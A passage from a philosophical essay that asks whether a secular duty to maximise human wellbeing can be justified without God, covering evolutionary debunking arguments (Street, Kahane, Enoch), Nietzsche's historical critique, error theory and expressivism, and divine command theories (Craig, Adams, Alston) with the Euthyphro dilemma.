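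Sterba's compromise is also incomplete. Russell ranks reasons of each kind as high, intermediate or low, which gives nine possible combinations, and the argument settles only two of them. It doesn't cover a conflict between Ruth's ordinary family car and a stranger's basic needs. Sterba concludes that we should use only the resources we need for a decent life, since distant people and future generations have basic needs too. Russell points out that "a decent life" is vague. Some couples could live decently in two heated rooms with an old car, while others would insist on two new cars and a cottage in northern Michigan.

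Even the demanding version falls short of the wellbeing axiom. If two strangers each needed Ruth's medicine as much as she did, and half her dose would save each of them, a maximiser would tell her to give it up. Sterba's argument doesn't require her to, because all three have high-ranking reasons.

### Huffling's objection to a basic norm

Sterba's *An Ethics without God That Is Compatible with Darwinian Evolution* (2024) rests ethics on a single norm, that we should treat all relevant interests fairly. Sterba compares this norm to the axioms of logic and mathematics, which nobody had to make true. He also argues that divine command theorists violate Hume's rule against deriving an "ought" from an "is", because they try to derive duties from the fact that God exists. He thinks an "ought" has to rest on a more basic "ought".

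In *Can Ethics Exist Without God?*, Huffling (2025) criticises this norm from the standpoint of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas and finds it "more stipulated than demonstrated". He argues that logic and mathematics describe what is so, whereas ethics prescribes what people should do, so comparing the norm to them can't explain why it binds us. He also doubts that an abstract principle could oblige anybody, since most philosophers think abstract things have no causal power.

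Huffling agrees with Sterba that morality depends on human nature. Sterba imagines our nature changing so that anyone stabbed in the chest dies and immediately revives, feeling intense pleasure. He concludes that we would then be required to stab people as often as possible. Huffling replies that human nature is fixed, because God has eternally willed what it is and what is good for it. On this view, God directs all creatures towards the ends that suit their natures, and human beings reach theirs by following moral law. Without a designer, he argues, human nature would have no such ends, and we could derive no duties from it.

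Huffling is right that calling a norm basic doesn't make it binding, and this applies to the wellbeing axiom as much as to Sterba's norm. His point about causal power is weaker. If obligations had to cause people to act, nobody could ever break one. A designer's purpose doesn't create a duty by itself either. If parents have a child so that somebody will run the family farm, the child still has no duty to become a farmer. Huffling can answer that God's purposes, unlike the parents', are always good for us. But then what is good for us explains why we should follow them, and a humanist can appeal to that directly. Huffling also doesn't address Sterba's argument against egoism, since he criticises only the norm of fairness.

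### Duties from reason, demands and agreement

Secular philosophers have other ways to explain duty. Njoroge (2018), in *Objection Sustained*, distinguishes replies to Anscombe that base obligation on God's commands, on society's commands, or on necessary truths that need no commander. Stephen Darwall, an American philosopher, accepts part of Anscombe's case. He holds that obligation involves demands that someone can address to us, but that they needn't come from God, a view Stern examines in *Divine Commands and Secular Demands*. If a man is standing on your foot, you can tell him that it hurts and hope that he cares about pain. You can also demand that he move, because it is your foot and he has no right to stand on it. Darwall thinks that any of us can make such demands, on our own behalf or as members of the moral community. This explains the difference between a bad state of affairs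 and a wrong that someone can complain about, which Harris's ranking leaves out. It also gives us reason to doubt that maximising is a duty, because it is far from clear that Ruth's neighbours are entitled to demand everything she could usefully give.

Immanuel Kant found the authority for duty in reason. He held that we should act only on principles we could will everyone to follow. Someone who borrows money with a false promise to repay it relies on other people's trust, but if everyone made false promises when short of money, there would be no trust to exploit. For Kant, the false promise is therefore contrary to reason, whatever the borrower wants and whether or not anybody has forbidden it. In Sterba's special issue, Anne Jeffrey and Kelsey Maglio argue that Kant's approach makes an objective ethics possible without God, although they think belief in God strengthens it. Critics doubt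 that the liar's mistake is one of reasoning, since he may be happy to make an exception of himself. Even if Kant's account works, it doesn't yield a duty to maximise wellbeing. Kant thought we must help others, but he left us some freedom over whom to help and how much. He also forbade treating people merely as means, so the surgeon may not kill one visitor to save five patients.

Contractualists base duty on what people could justify to one another. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if nobody could justify it by principles that others couldn't reasonably reject. He imagined a technician, Jones, trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. We can rescue him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If enough people are watching, their lost enjoyment will outweigh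 his pain, and a maximiser will have to leave him there until the match is over. Scanlon thought that we must rescue him, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his. Rawls's veil of ignorance also protects whoever would do worst, and Harsanyi could use a similar choice to support maximising only by ruling out caution. A person who doesn't care about justifying himself to others may ignore all these arguments, but on Scanlon's view he still acts wrongly when he leaves Jones to suffer, because the wrongness depends on what Jones could reasonably reject, not on what motivates his potential rescuer.

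## Whether evolution or history explains the axiom away

Defences of the wellbeing axiom all rely on judgements that seem obvious, such as that agony is bad or that we must rescue Jones from his electric shocks. A sceptic can ask why these judgements seem obvious. Suppose a friend tells you that your train leaves at 9.15, and you later discover that they picked the time at random. The train may still leave at 9.15, but you no longer have any reason to think it does. A sceptic who makes a debunking argument applies the same reasoning to a whole belief system, and concludes that its beliefs are unjustified because what caused them had nothing to do with their truth. Sceptics have traced humanist values to two such causes, natural selection and Christianity.

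### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives the best-known evolutionary version. Her target is realism about everything we value, not only about morality. She argues as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. A realist must say either that this influence has no relation to the truth about value, or that it has one.
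3. If it has none, our values are probably mostly wrong. Selection pushed our ancestors towards whatever left more descendants, and only an extraordinary coincidence would make that match the truth. Street compares it to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer.
4. If there is a relation, the realist will probably say that our ancestors did better because they could detect what was really good. But a simpler explanation is available. Valuing their children made them feed and protect their children, and this left more descendants whether or not the children's lives had any value.
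5. So the realist must accept either a sweeping scepticism or a poor piece of science.

To support the first step, Street points out that people almost everywhere think they should stay alive, put their own children before strangers and return favours. Nobody has found a society that mostly believes the reverse. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food. Street thinks our moral opinions grow out of simpler inclinations, and that we inherit the inclinations rather than the opinions. If we had evolved to be more like lions, men might feel that they should kill other men's babies, and our philosophers would probably have reached different conclusions. She admits that such evolutionary explanations are partly speculative, and says her conclusion depends on their being roughly right.

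The fourth step is crucial. Any explanation of why it helped our ancestors to see cliffs has to mention cliffs, because people who saw cliffs that weren't there, or missed ones that were, would have done badly. Loving their children also helped them, but we can explain why without mentioning that children are worth loving.

Street argues that realists can't rely on careful thought to correct the errors, because we can only test some of our values against others. If selection distorted all of them, the values we test with are distorted too. This is a serious problem for a humanist who relies on reflective equilibrium. Street herself concludes that realism is wrong, rather than our values.

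### Which parts of the axiom are at risk?

Natural selection explains our belief in some parts of the axiom better than others. It easily explains why we think pain is bad, since an animal that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. It also explains why we might care only about humans, since our ancestors depended on cooperation from other people and not from animals such as hens. But it is much harder to see why selection would make anyone care about all human beings equally.

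De Lazari-Radek and Singer used this last point to defend impartial benevolence against egoism. The philosopher Roger Crisp objected that selection wouldn't favour egoism either. It would favour something like helping relatives according to how many genes they share with us. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, since brothers share on average half his genes and cousins an eighth. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept that selection wouldn't produce exactly egoism. They reply that looking after yourself usually helps you to leave descendants, while making sacrifices for strangers outside your group usually doesn't. On their view, selection gave us a general ability to reason because it was useful, and we can use it to recognise that a stranger's good matters as much as our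 own, just as we can use it to prove theorems that never helped our ancestors to survive. They call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

Even if it works, it protects only the claim that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that this claim is empty until we know what is good for people, and that beliefs about pain and pleasure are among the easiest to explain by natural selection. If such an explanation discredits egoism, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. We would then have a duty to care equally about everyone's good without knowing what that good was. The theories of wellbeing most likely to survive would be those that selection seems least likely to favour, such as the theory that the best life consists in celibate communion with God.

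De Lazari-Radek and Singer had answered that if selection explains every theory of wellbeing, no theory is worse off than its rivals. Kahane replies by imagining people who disagree about why their cult leader is great, then learn that they all admire him only because they were brainwashed. They should stop assuming that he is great rather than resume arguing about why.

Kahane's objection seems right. A humanist can say that the badness of pain still seems certain after careful reflection, whatever part natural selection played in that belief. But a mother can say the same about her special duty to her son, so an evolutionary argument can't discredit only the beliefs a maximiser wants to reject. Andes (2019) argues in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* that benevolence is also open to debunking.

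Crisp has since come closer to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, mainly for other reasons. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) imagines two acts that involve the same injustice, one of which produces more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that we have a reason to prefer the act that produces more happiness. He is less sure that he has a reason to prefer an outcome merely because he does better in it and another innocent person does worse. The first judgement is about as secure as a moral judgement can be, but it holds only when everything else is equal. Crisp allows that rights or loyalty to friends might outweigh happiness in other cases, so he has defended the weak reading of the axiom, not the duty to maximise.

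### Does selection lead us to the good by another route?

Some realists accept that our ancestors couldn't detect moral truths but deny that getting them right would take a coincidence. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, offers an evolutionary explanation that he compares to a pre-established harmony. Two clocks can agree without affecting each other because the same person set both. Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection leads creatures to value what helps them survive, so their values will roughly match the moral truths even though those truths didn't cause them to hold those values.

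We can easily adapt this argument to wellbeing. Creatures that hate pain avoid injury and live longer. If pain really is bad, then their belief that it is bad is true, but selection produced that belief for reasons unrelated to its truth.

This reply assumes part of the axiom, that survival is good or that pain is bad, when the sceptic was asking what entitles us to such premises. A lion that could reason might argue in the same way that killing a rival's cubs is good, that selection has led lions to value it, and that lions are therefore reliable judges of value. We would reject the lion's premise, but only by relying on our own values.

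Enoch's defenders fairly reply, as Kahane also reports, that we can't show our eyesight is reliable without trusting some of our perceptions, yet nobody concludes that we should stop trusting our eyesight. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, makes a related argument that evolution gives realists no extra reason to worry, whether or not pain is bad. If pain is bad, selection has happened to lead us to the truth. If it isn't, we are badly mistaken about value, but we would have been mistaken whatever the history of our species.

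So a humanist who already has good reason to think wellbeing matters can keep that belief after accepting that evolution influenced it, but Enoch's explanation can't supply the reason. It also doesn't support the rest of the axiom, because survival can be good without being the only good, and without our having to maximise anything. And if we may assume that survival is good, a parent may assume that favouring one's children is good, and conclude that selection led parents to the truth about that too.

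Street thinks that even pain doesn't support realism. Suppose a drug makes a patient enjoy the sensation in his broken leg. It is hard to believe that the sensation itself still gives him a reason to stop it. If we reply that a sensation he enjoys isn't pain, we admit that pain is bad partly because the sufferer minds it, and minding is an attitude. A humanist can accept this, because whether someone has a toothache also depends on what they feel, yet it isn't a matter of opinion. But Street discusses only the sufferer's own reason to stop the pain. The axiom also requires your pain to give me a reason, and my own dislike of pain doesn't explain why it should.

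### Harrison's argument for a god

Harrison's claim that all reasons come from a god leads him to argue that theists have less to fear from debunking than atheists do. Nobody can argue for evolution, or for anything else, without assuming that evidence gives us reasons to believe things, so those reasons are safe from debunking. But if reasons just exist, with no mind behind them, we can't infer that there are moral reasons as well, any more than we can infer unicorns from elephants. If it helped our ancestors merely to have the impression that they ought to help one another, we can explain the impression without supposing that it is true. Harrison thinks we should then treat it as a useful hallucination.

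He thinks a theist can do better. If reasons are what a god wants us to think and do, then the god wants us to believe what is true. In a dangerous world, people who try to believe what is true tend to live longer. So the god probably wishes us well, and a god who wishes us all well would also want us to look after ourselves and one another. We should then expect there to be moral reasons, and their existence helps explain why we seem to have them.

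The weakest step is the inference that a god who wants us to believe the truth is also kind. A general wants his scouts to know where the enemy is, but he may be quite willing to lose them. Harrison's argument also requires that the god helped give us our moral impressions. If natural selection fully explains those impressions, the explanation needs neither the god's wishes nor the atheist's moral truths. If it doesn't, the atheist can also appeal to what selection leaves out, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer do when they appeal to reason. Harrison accepts that a successful evolutionary explanation of belief in gods would, other things being equal, discredit that belief too.

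Two other contributors to Sterba's special issue disagree about whether a god helps to support morality. Yuanxin Liu replies to Harrison that consensus guarantees ethics better than gods do, and that understanding how different groups adapted to different conditions can help us reach consensus. Agreement would make a moral rule more stable, but whole societies have agreed that slavery was acceptable. Elif Nur Balci, who draws on the Mu'tazilite school of Islamic theology, thinks that evolution leaves objective morality intact but that a consistent defence of this view requires God.

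### Living on a Christian inheritance

The historical argument is older than Street's. In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), Friedrich Nietzsche mocked the novelist George Eliot and other English moralists who had given up God and clung all the more firmly to Christian morality. He thought Christianity was a single system, so anyone who gave up belief in God lost the right to its morality. The English supposed that they knew good and evil by intuition, but Nietzsche replied that their intuitions were a result of Christianity's long rule and that they had forgotten this origin. Sidgwick was defending self-evident axioms in Cambridge at about this time, and the charge applies to him as much as to Eliot.

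Nietzsche also rejected wellbeing as a goal. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he argued that great suffering had produced everything that elevated humanity, and that a comfortable life for all would make people contemptible.

The British historian Tom Holland makes a milder form of the historical claim in *Dominion* (2019). He argues that Western concern for the weak and belief in equal human dignity come from Christianity, even among people who reject it. The Greeks and Romans, he says, mostly admired strength and saw nothing noble in a crucified slave. The British philosopher John Gray, an atheist, is harsher in *Straw Dogs* (2002), where he treats humanism as a Christian faith that has dropped God but kept the ideas that humans differ in kind from other animals and that history can save them.

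Historians can dispute how much of this is true. Centuries before Christ, Buddhists taught compassion for every being that can suffer, without basing it on a creator's commands. In China in the fifth century BC, Mozi urged equal concern for everyone and judged customs by whether they benefited people, although he also appealed to the will of Heaven. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite several religious traditions as evidence that thoughtful people converge on benevolence. Crisp thinks they overstate the case, because most of these traditions tie our duties to particular roles and relationships, but concern for strangers still had more than one source.

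Pinker answered Nietzsche in a 2018 interview, which an essay in The Agonist Journal quotes and attacks, by giving two secular grounds for morality. The first is that I can't hope to convince you that only my interests count just because I am me. The second is that everyone is better off when people treat each other well, so each of us has a selfish interest in everyone being moral.

The essay, whose author is also an atheist, objects that Nietzsche never thought everybody would stop being compassionate without God. It adds that many interests really conflict, and that Pinker's humanism is a Christian inheritance. The first objection is fair. Nietzsche asked what entitles unbelievers to this particular morality, and that question would remain even if they all behaved well.

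Pinker's grounds also prove less than he needs. A tyrant with a loyal army doesn't have to convince anyone that only his interests count. And if I benefit when everyone is honest, I may benefit more when everyone else is honest and I'm not. Pinker's first point is stronger as a request for consistency. If I think my pain gives you a reason to stop hurting me, I should either accept that your pain gives me the same reason or explain why it doesn't. But Nietzsche would have answered that great men and ordinary ones differ in ways that matter, so Pinker still has to argue that they don't.

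### When does the origin of a belief matter?

We can't refute a belief just by describing its origin, because where a belief came from and what justifies it are different questions. The chemist August Kekulé said that he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its tail. Nobody now doubts the structure on that account, because chemists have tested it. Kahane makes a related point about evolutionary debunking, that it can remove our justification for a moral belief but can't show that the belief is false.

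The origin of a belief matters when it was our only evidence for the belief. If you believe that a painting is by Vermeer only because the dealer said so, you should stop believing it when you learn that he says so about every painting. If you have also tested the paint and traced the previous owners, his dishonesty matters much less. The cases in between, where an irrelevant cause only partly explains the belief, are harder. Schechter discusses the natural view that we should then become less confident, and notes that the philosopher Adam Elga has defended a very different one.

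Crisp compares moral beliefs to arithmetic, pointing out that an evolutionary explanation of our ability to add doesn't make us doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that evolution threatens ethics more than arithmetic, because an ancestor who got sums wrong would have suffered for it, whereas false moral beliefs could have been just as useful as true ones.

A humanist should therefore ask what supports each part of the axiom apart from its history. Someone who learned from a priest that suffering is bad can find plenty of support for it in their own experience of being ill. The belief in equal human worth is more vulnerable. If the only reason for it was that God made everyone in his image, an unbeliever needs another, such as the lack of any relevant difference between one person's pain and another's. But that reason applies to animals too. Gray's charge therefore most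 weakens the axiom's restriction to humans, which many humanists have already given up.

### If there are no moral truths

Some philosophers conclude that there are no moral facts for our moral beliefs to match. The error theorist J. L. Mackie began *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) by denying that there are any objective values.

Mackie had two main arguments against objective values. Moral codes differ greatly between societies, and he thought that people's ways of life explain this better than some societies seeing moral facts more clearly than others. He also argued that objective values would be "queer", meaning unlike anything else we know of. They would be facts that somehow demanded action from everyone, whatever anyone wanted, and we would need a special faculty to detect them.

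The first argument is inconclusive, because people have also disagreed about the age of the earth. The second is stronger, but it may also rule out reasons for belief. If a fact can't give anyone a reason to act, it is hard to see how a fossil can give anyone a reason to believe in evolution. An error theorist who rejects both kinds of reason can't say that we ought to believe the error theory. Harrison, who thinks a demand without a mind behind it is incoherent and not merely queer, complains that Mackie never made clear what the queerness was, and suspects him of confusing reasons with motives.

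If Mackie was right, neither "we ought to maximise human wellbeing" nor "we ought to obey God" is true. He still thought people should invent a morality that makes up for their limited sympathy with one another, but he called the demand that everyone always maximise the general happiness "the ethics of fantasy".

The British philosopher A. J. Ayer was an emotivist, one of an early group of non-cognitivists. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he argued that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" adds nothing factual to "You stole that money". The added words only express disapproval, as a tone of horror would. On this view, "wellbeing is good" is something like a cheer for wellbeing. Ayer still cared about ethics, and he served as president of the British Humanist Association in the 1960s.

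The philosopher Peter Geach raised the best-known difficulty for this view. In the argument "If suffering is bad, factory farming is bad; suffering is bad; so factory farming is bad," someone who asserts only the first premise hasn't condemned suffering. But the argument is valid only if "suffering is bad" means the same in both premises, so it can't just be an expression of disapproval. Later expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, have tried to solve the problem by explaining logical mistakes in ethics as clashes between attitudes. Someone who accepts the "if" sentence and hates suffering, but has no objection to factory farming, has attitudes that clash. Philosophers still dispute whether this accounts for everything we do with moral arguments.

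### The axiom as a commitment

A humanist could accept much of this and still adopt the axiom as a commitment. Street's positive view shows how such a commitment could be more than a whim. On one version, what a person has reason to do depends on which values they would keep if they thought all their values through together. A man who despises foreigners can then be wrong by his own standards, because he might not keep his contempt if he saw clearly what foreigners are like and what else he cares about. On this view, explaining how our values evolved doesn't undermine them, because what is good for us to do depends on those values, wherever they came from.

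But few people's values seem likely to lead them to the axiom. Most of us care intensely about our own children and friends, and would still do so after much reflection. Kahane argues that a strictly impartial morality is extremely hard to defend if moral truth depends on attitudes like ours. Many humanists are committed to reducing suffering and helping people live well, and their organisations have voted for these aims, but hardly any humanists are committed to maximising wellbeing. Someone can vow to maximise it, as a monk can vow to be poor, but that does not oblige anyone else to do so.

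A commitment of this kind is arbitrary in the sense that it depends on people's attitudes, even if they can't drop it at will. But they can still think torture would be wrong if everyone came to enjoy watching it. Blackburn points out that when we condemn torture in that case, we are expressing an attitude we have now, which expressivism allows us to have.

The commitment need not be arbitrary if people share enough other values, because those values can give them reasons to favour it over its rivals. A humanist can show a hesitant racist that his beliefs conflict with things he cares about more. But suppose a Nietzschean aristocrat has thought everything through, knows all the facts and still values only greatness. On Street's view, he has made no mistake, and the humanist can offer him no reason that he must accept. The humanist can still oppose him out of concern for other people, and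 protect them from him.

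## Whether God is a less arbitrary foundation

A theist will say that the Nietzschean aristocrat is mistaken even if all his values fit together, because what is good doesn't depend on what he values. William Lane Craig turns this thought into an argument for God's existence, which Gel (2026), in *Objectively Wrong!*, examines:

1. If there is no God, there are no objective moral values or duties.
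2. There are objective moral values and duties.
3. So there is a God.

When Craig calls the Holocaust "objectively" wrong, he means that it would still have been wrong if the Nazis had won the war and brainwashed everyone into approving of it. A humanist who is a moral realist agrees, and so has to reject Craig's first premise, that there are no objective moral values if God does not exist.

Craig grounds moral value in God's nature and moral duties in God's commands. He holds that God is the greatest conceivable being and therefore perfectly good, and that God is also the standard that makes other things good. In the Notre Dame debate, he called God "the locus and paradigm of moral value" and described him as loving, generous, faithful and kind by nature. God's commands express that nature, and Craig summarises them as loving God and loving our neighbour.

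Craig's view is attractive because it implies that a guard who tortures prisoners does wrong even if his whole country approves, and that he must answer to God for it. On this view, the standard he violates existed before his country and the human species, and no change in human opinion could alter it.

Craig recognises that humanists also have a stopping point, the claim that whatever makes human lives go better is good. He calls stopping there "premature because of its arbitrariness and implausibility". He thinks it is arbitrary because an atheist could just as well have stopped at the flourishing of ants or mice. He thinks it is implausible because the humanist has to suppose that badness somehow attaches to a man's beating his wife, and goodness to a mother's nursing her baby. If the universe is only matter, Craig sees no reason why such properties should exist or attach to anything.

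The American philosopher Robert Adams developed a more careful theory of the same kind. In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), he argued that God is the Good itself and that other things are excellent to the extent they resemble God, much as Plato thought that beautiful things share in Beauty itself. Adams's theory of duty is a version of divine command theory, on which an act is wrong if it violates the commands of a loving God.

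Adams first offered this as an account of what some Jewish and Christian believers mean by "wrong", since atheists don't mean it. In *Divine Command Metaethics*, Adams (1979) drops the claim about meaning and applies the theory to everyone. On this version, to be wrong is to be contrary to a loving God's commands, in roughly the way that water is H2O, so an atheist can use the word correctly, and know that theft is wrong, without knowing what wrongness is. A god who commanded cruelty for its own sake would not be loving, so on Adams's theory it would not be wrong to disobey.

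### The Euthyphro dilemma

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets a man who is prosecuting his father for murder and feels sure the gods approve. Socrates asks him whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Philosophers now usually ask this about God's commands. Does God command kindness because it is right, or is it right because God commands it?

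If God commands kindness because it is right, then kindness was right before the command, and God is at most a perfectly reliable guide to a morality he didn't make. Some Christians accept this. C. S. Lewis, whom Gel quotes, thought God commands only what is good in itself, and that we ought to do it even in the impossible case where God had not commanded it. The British philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that some moral truths are necessary and not up to God, while God's commands add further duties, a position that *God and morality* tries to improve. Both views leave the humanist free to appeal to the same moral truths.

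If kindness is right only because God commands it, then he had no moral reason to command kindness instead of cruelty, and if he had commanded cruelty, cruelty would have been right. Few theists want to say this. Callahan (2021), in *Could God Love Cruelty?*, offers a partial defence of those who do. She argues that even if God's will fixes every moral fact, logic limits what could count as a moral system, and that these limits greatly weaken the worry about cruelty. They may, but a limit on what counts as a moral system seems to be the wrong kind of reason why God couldn't make cruelty right. We would ordinarily say that the reason is what cruelty does to the victim.

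Craig and Adams reply that the dilemma leaves out a third possibility, which is that God commands kindness because he is loving by nature. On their view, his nature makes it impossible for him to command cruelty for its own sake, so his commands are not whims. His nature is also the standard of goodness, so he does not consult a standard outside himself.

Critics then ask whether cruelty would be right if God commanded it, even granting that he couldn't. On the usual logic of "if" sentences like this, anything follows from an impossible supposition, so it is true both that cruelty would be right and that it would be wrong. But some sentences of this kind seem false. "If there were a largest prime number, mathematicians would be astonished" sounds true, while "if there were a largest prime number, mathematicians would be unsurprised" does not. Adams can avoid this puzzle, since on his theory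 nobody is obliged to obey an unloving god.

The reply that God's commands follow from God's nature answers the charge that morality rests on a whim. But it makes the commands less important, since the account now depends on the claim that goodness is identical to God's nature.

### Asking people whether God could make a wrong act right

Psychologists have put a form of Socrates's question to religious children. Nucci and Turiel (1993), in *God's Word, Religious Rules*, asked 64 Amish-Mennonite children, aged 10 to 16, about four moral rules and seven non-moral religious rules. They also asked 64 Dutch Reformed Calvinist children whether a command from God could make a harmful act right, and repeated the basic design with 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children. The children thought that moral rules applied to people outside their religion and did not depend on God having said anything,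 but they didn't think this about the non-moral rules. *The Role of Religion in the Domain Theory of Moral Development* (1997) reports a similar result for typical moral rules among 51 Orthodox Jewish adolescents.

Kunzman (2003), in *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education*, examines the interviews that Nucci later published. The interviewers asked about stealing: whether religious authorities could drop the rule against it, whether people whose religion had no such rule could steal, whether stealing would be all right if God had said nothing about it, and whether it would be right if God had said we should steal. Over 90% of the children thought moral offences were wrong even for people whose religion had no rule against them. Of the reasons they gave, 40% of the Mennonite children's and 75% of the Jewish children's focused on the harm or injustice of the act.

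Kunzman points out that most of these questions concern a God who is silent, so the answers can't show what believers think when God has spoken. The question about a command to steal has a different problem. For these children God is good by definition, so to answer it they have to imagine that their God doesn't exist and that someone else has taken his place. Faith, a 17-year-old, saw this when an interviewer asked her whether it would be all right to kill if God were a different kind of God. She said she didn't know, because "That changes the whole thing."

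In *Children Deny that God Could Change Morality*, Reinecke and Solomon (2023) tested younger children, 129 Americans aged 4 to 9, over video calls. Each child heard about pairs of characters who disagreed about, for example, whether it is okay to stomp on someone's foot, whether it is okay to steal food for a hungry person, or whether germs are smaller than houses. The child chose a side, then said whether God could make the opposite true and how sure they were. Reinecke and Solomon scored the answers from 1 (very sure that God couldn't) to 8 (very sure that God could). The table shows how far the average score was from the midpoint, in standard deviations, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large.

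| Kind of claim | Ages 4 to 6 | Ages 7 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Widely shared moral claims | God couldn't change it (0.80) | God couldn't change it (1.13) |
| Controversial moral claims | God couldn't change it (0.48) | No clear view (0.29) |
| Physical facts | God couldn't change it (0.60) | No clear view (0.03) |

The younger children also denied that God could change physical facts, so their answers about morality may only show that they thought his powers were limited. The older children's answers are more interesting, because they were much surer that God couldn't make foot-stomping okay than that he couldn't change the physical world. Reinecke and Solomon admit that some children may have told them what God *would* do rather than what he *could* do, although they think this unlikely.

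Reinecke and Horne (2018), in *Immutable morality*, found the same pattern more starkly in two experiments. Participants thought God could make physically and even logically impossible things happen, but could not turn some wrong acts into right ones. When people who believe God can do the logically impossible say he "couldn't" make a wrong act right, they may mean that a good God never would, rather than that it is impossible in the philosopher's sense.

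Reinecke and Horne take the belief that morality depends on God to imply that God could change morality. This follows if God's will alone makes acts right, but the experiments suggest that many people don't hold that theory when they think about clear cases. Craig also denies that God could make cruelty right, because he thinks God's nature is fixed. A follower of Craig and an atheist moral realist would give the same answers in all these studies, so the studies can't show which of them is right. Nor can they show that the children are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* criticises researchers in this tradition, including Nucci, for sometimes showing that a judgement is a moral one and then writing as though they had shown it to be true.

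### The metre bar

If God's nature is the standard of goodness, we need to know how a person could be a standard. The American philosopher William Alston compared God to the metal bar near Paris that used to define the metre. A table was a metre long if it matched the bar. The bar did not have to match anything, and anyone who asked what made the bar a metre long had misunderstood what a standard is. Similarly, Alston thought that a kind person is good because she resembles God, and that God does not have to meet any further standard.

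Alston compares God, as the standard of goodness, to the metal bar that once defined the metre. The committee that chose the bar could have picked a longer one without making a mistake, but nobody thinks we could likewise have picked a cruel being as the standard of goodness. Alston needed the comparison only to show that a particular thing can be a standard. It does show that, but it doesn't show that God is the standard of goodness.

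In *A Critique of the Neo-Platonist Theory of Moral Value*, Büttner and Dolby (2025) argue that Craig's use of the comparison is circular. When asked why God's nature should be the standard, Craig answers that God is by definition worthy of worship, and that only a morally perfect being could be. That is like recommending the metre bar as the standard of length because it is exactly a metre long. To avoid the circle, Craig must identify God without calling him good, for example as the loving and compassionate being that the Bible describes.

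Büttner and Dolby argue that if being good means being loving and compassionate as the God of scripture is, then God's existence does not matter. We know what would count as a griffin, an animal with a lion's body and an eagle's head and wings, although there are none. We can likewise tell who is good whether or not the God of scripture exists.

Craig and Adams would answer that they are explaining what goodness is, and that Büttner and Dolby treat the explanation as a definition of the word. That is a fair answer, and if goodness really is resemblance to an existing God, there is no goodness without him. But resemblance in character doesn't usually require both parties to exist, since a real detective can resemble Sherlock Holmes. A theist therefore has to explain why a nurse who sits up all night with a dying stranger would not be good if there were no God, although she would be just as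 kind and the stranger just as grateful. The American philosopher Wes Morriston pressed this objection against Craig, and Büttner and Dolby endorse it.

They add that some human virtues have no obvious model in God. An all-powerful being faces no danger and so doesn't need courage, and Jesus, who Christians believe never sinned, had nothing to be sorry for. Adams could reply that a person can resemble God without copying him, as a soldier who risks her life for a friend resembles God in love. That seems right, but it means we decide which resemblances count by asking which of her qualities are admirable.

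### Is love good because God is loving?

Morriston and others have therefore applied Socrates's question to God's character instead of his commands. They ask whether God is good because he is loving and just, or whether love and justice are good because God has them.

If God is good because he is loving, then love makes anyone who has it good, and a humanist can say the same without mentioning God. So Alston gave the other answer, that love is good because God is loving. The American philosopher Jeremy Koons objected in 2012 that this leaves us unable to say why God is good. We can't cite his mercy, because on Alston's view mercy is good only because God is the standard. If we can't appeal to anything we admire in God, we have no reason to prefer him as a standard to an equally powerful but spiteful being.

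One theist answer, from Alston, is that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that stopping at an individual is no worse than stopping at a principle such as "love is good". This is a reasonable defence of theism, but Craig complained that humanists stop too early, and Büttner and Dolby point out that a theist who replies that everyone has to stop somewhere has given up the advantage theism was supposed to have. They also think Craig is confused when he calls God a "natural stopping point", because a chain of reasons has to end in a claim, and God is not a claim. In practice the theist stops at something like "it is good to be loving", where an atheist can stop as well.

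The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski looks for an answer in God's motives. She agrees that a command without a reason would be arbitrary, but thinks love is a motive that needs no further reason. If a mother feeds her child out of love, we don't ask why she loves the child. However, spite is a motive too, and we still have to explain why acting from love is admirable and acting from spite isn't.

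Adams's answer is the best of these. We begin with a rough idea of excellence, which includes the condition that most of the things we confidently admire must be excellent, and then ask what fits that idea. A spiteful god wouldn't fit, which rules out Koons's rival. Büttner and Dolby call this circular because it relies on our conviction that love is admirable. It is less circular than they suppose, since how we find out what goodness is can differ from what makes things good. In the same way, we can recognise water by its look and taste, although its chemical composition is what makes it water.

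Their other criticism is harder to answer. A utilitarian can follow the same method, starting from cases where wrong acts cause misery, and conclude that wrongness is the failure to maximise wellbeing. The method supports God as the foundation only if we already have reason to think he exists and fits the description better than anything else.

### Wielenberg's brute moral facts

Erik Wielenberg thinks that morality needs no being as its foundation. In his view, some moral truths are brute facts, which could not have been otherwise and which nothing explains. One might be that pain is bad in itself. Other moral truths follow from these together with ordinary facts. For example, stomping on someone's foot is wrong because it hurts.

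Craig thinks this mysterious attachment of badness to events makes atheist morality implausible. *Groundless Morals*, a reply to Craig, answers that weirdness alone is no objection. It traces the badness of pain to a relation between two universals, or general features that many things can share: painfulness and badness. We already accept that some relations of this kind, such as orange being more like red than like blue, hold without anyone having made them so.

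Wielenberg also has an argument from parity, meaning that theists are in the same position as he is:

1. Theists such as Craig and Adams believe that there is a perfectly good being who deserves worship.
2. This is itself a claim about value.
3. They think nothing outside God explains why it is true.
4. So they too accept a basic truth about value with no deeper explanation, and can't object to an atheist's foundation merely because nothing explains it.

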